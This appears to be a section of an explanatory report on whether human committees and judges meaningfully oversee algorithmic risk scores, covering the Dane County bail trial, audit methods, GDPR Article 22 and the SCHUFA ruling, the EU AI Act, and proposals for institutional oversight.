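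The algorithm never decided a case, so the researchers could only set limits on how well it would have done alone. Among the 943 cases with the recommendation hidden, it would have required cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released. Their later behavior shows whether requiring bail would have been right. It would also have released 89 people for whom the judge required cash bail, and nobody can know what they would have done if released. The researchers calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed, using both groups of cases to narrow the range.

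Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge imposed unnecessary cash bail or released someone who then committed a crime. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in the number of releases followed by a crime. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive, but the data did not favor the algorithm at any ratio.

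Ben-Michael and colleagues call these results an illustration of their method because the results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. Raji and Liu (2025) report in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial. This judge may have been unusually good, or this algorithm unusually harsh, so the trial doesn't contradict the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most judges did worse than an algorithm.

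Raji and Liu also criticize the design. A judge who sees a recommendation in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing it every time. But if a judge responds less after many high-risk warnings, the trial would overestimate that effect. They suggest assigning the flag by decision-maker, so that some always see it and others never do. They simulated several judges using the Dane County data, and the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for one group of defendants. The simulation assumed that judges behave in these ways, so it shows only how much the design could matter if they do.

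An institution with many panels could follow this advice. An institution with only one could show the flag in some months and not in others, although in the months without it, members might still apply what they had learned from it. Either way, the institution would need about 900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%, and more if it assigned the flag by panel.

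The method also works only if the truth comes out after at least one of the possible decisions. An employer can see how the people it hires perform, but a misconduct panel that clears a student seldom learns whether it was right. Showing the score in randomly chosen cases can reveal how much it sways such a panel, but not whether it improves the panel's decisions. Withholding a flag is also fair only while there is real doubt about whether the flag helps, and it would be hard to justify hiding a warning that a woman may be killed.

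### Time per case and the wording of reasons

A panel that hears 60 cases a year can't run such a trial, but it can check its own records for warning signs, such as too little time spent on each case. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes the public policy scholar Ben Green as saying that human overseers often have many cases and little time. In Robodebt, an Australian program that matched welfare claims against tax records, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. TechDispatch reports that many processed the notices without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.

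Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more common. The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They abandoned 19 correct answers in each half, but their final estimates in those cases missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

An auditor can compare the time spent on a case with the time it takes to read the file. If a file takes 20 minutes to read and the committee decides the case in 6 minutes, the auditor should ask whether members read it beforehand. A long meeting proves little, since members may spend it finding reasons for what they decided in the first minute. Upheld flags also normally take less time than overrides, because many are clear cases.

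The other warning sign is in how the committee words its reasons. An auditor could take five decisions, remove the names, and ask a colleague to match each set of reasons to its case file. Someone guessing would get one right on average. If the colleague does little better over several rounds, the reasons contain almost nothing specific to the individual cases. Good results are weaker evidence that the committee is really deciding, especially if a language model wrote the reasons, because it can include details from the file that no member considered.

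### When a decision legally counts as human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. An institution might assume it can avoid the article by having a person sign each decision.

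The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not say what went into it, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to, as the German court that referred the case had pointed out.

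Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's statement that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court took this from the German court's account, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), and set no percentage that would count as drawing strongly on the score. In *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) goes further than the judgment and says that bank employees never contested the score.

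The ruling matters to any committee that buys its flags from a vendor. Under it, as under New York's Local Law 144, whether the law applies depends on how much weight people give a score. Merely agreeing with the score is poor evidence of that weight. A hiring panel's best defense would be its record of members' first judgements.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the people who oversee high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Barot explains that these people must be able to detect errors, depart from the output or stop the system, and must be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in Skitka's simulator knew that the aid made mistakes and still followed it.

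Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

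An older rule in English law, against fettering discretion, requires a public body to consider each case for itself and not mechanically follow a policy or someone else's opinion. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that an official who follows software without reflection could break this rule, though no court had yet applied it to automation bias. They cite a 1970 case in which a housing minister refused planning permission because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A committee that follows a flag in the same way could also break the rule. The rule covers public bodies such as the police, but not a private employer's hiring panel.

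Automation bias would be difficult to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson note that some claims could succeed without proving it, for example if officials plainly ignored relevant evidence. But a claim that officials had come to depend on a system would need data on how often they departed from it, which governments may not collect or publish.

None of these laws requires anyone to check whether people improve on the software. Committee B makes more errors than the software would alone, but it might still satisfy all of these laws, because it rejects some flags and its members may be well aware of automation bias.

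### Whether human oversight legitimizes bad tools

Green takes this objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm because the promise of human review makes a flawed tool seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. TechDispatch describes a similar problem using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the driver.

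Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

People do sometimes oversee algorithms well. The Allegheny hotline workers caught many scores that were too low, and the judge in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the algorithm would have. These examples count against a general claim that oversight fails, but they don't undermine Green's proposal, under which each agency would provide this kind of evidence about its own staff.

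Another reply is to accept that overseers will fail and plan for it. TechDispatch summarizes a 2023 proposal by Laux called institutionalised distrust. Organizations would justify each system in writing, limit how long overseers serve, have several people decide together, and test their oversight and publish the results. People affected could challenge decisions in court. Laux concedes that this would not remove all risk from AI systems. Group decisions alone are also a doubtful safeguard, since the groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment followed wrong predictions more often than individuals did.

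The public approval Green proposes can make a bad tool look respectable, just as human review can, especially if the evidence comes from the vendor or from a different population. Approval also comes before the tool is in use, so it can't show whether the committee later becomes less careful. An institution therefore needs to justify the tool before using it and carry out audits afterwards.

Green's criticism is strongest against institutions that cite their committee as a safeguard but have never tested it. An institution can answer the criticism by deciding before an audit what result would make it stop using the flag. For example, it might stop if the committee catches fewer than a quarter of the wrong flags in its test cases. If no result would make it stop, the audit only gives the tool more credibility.
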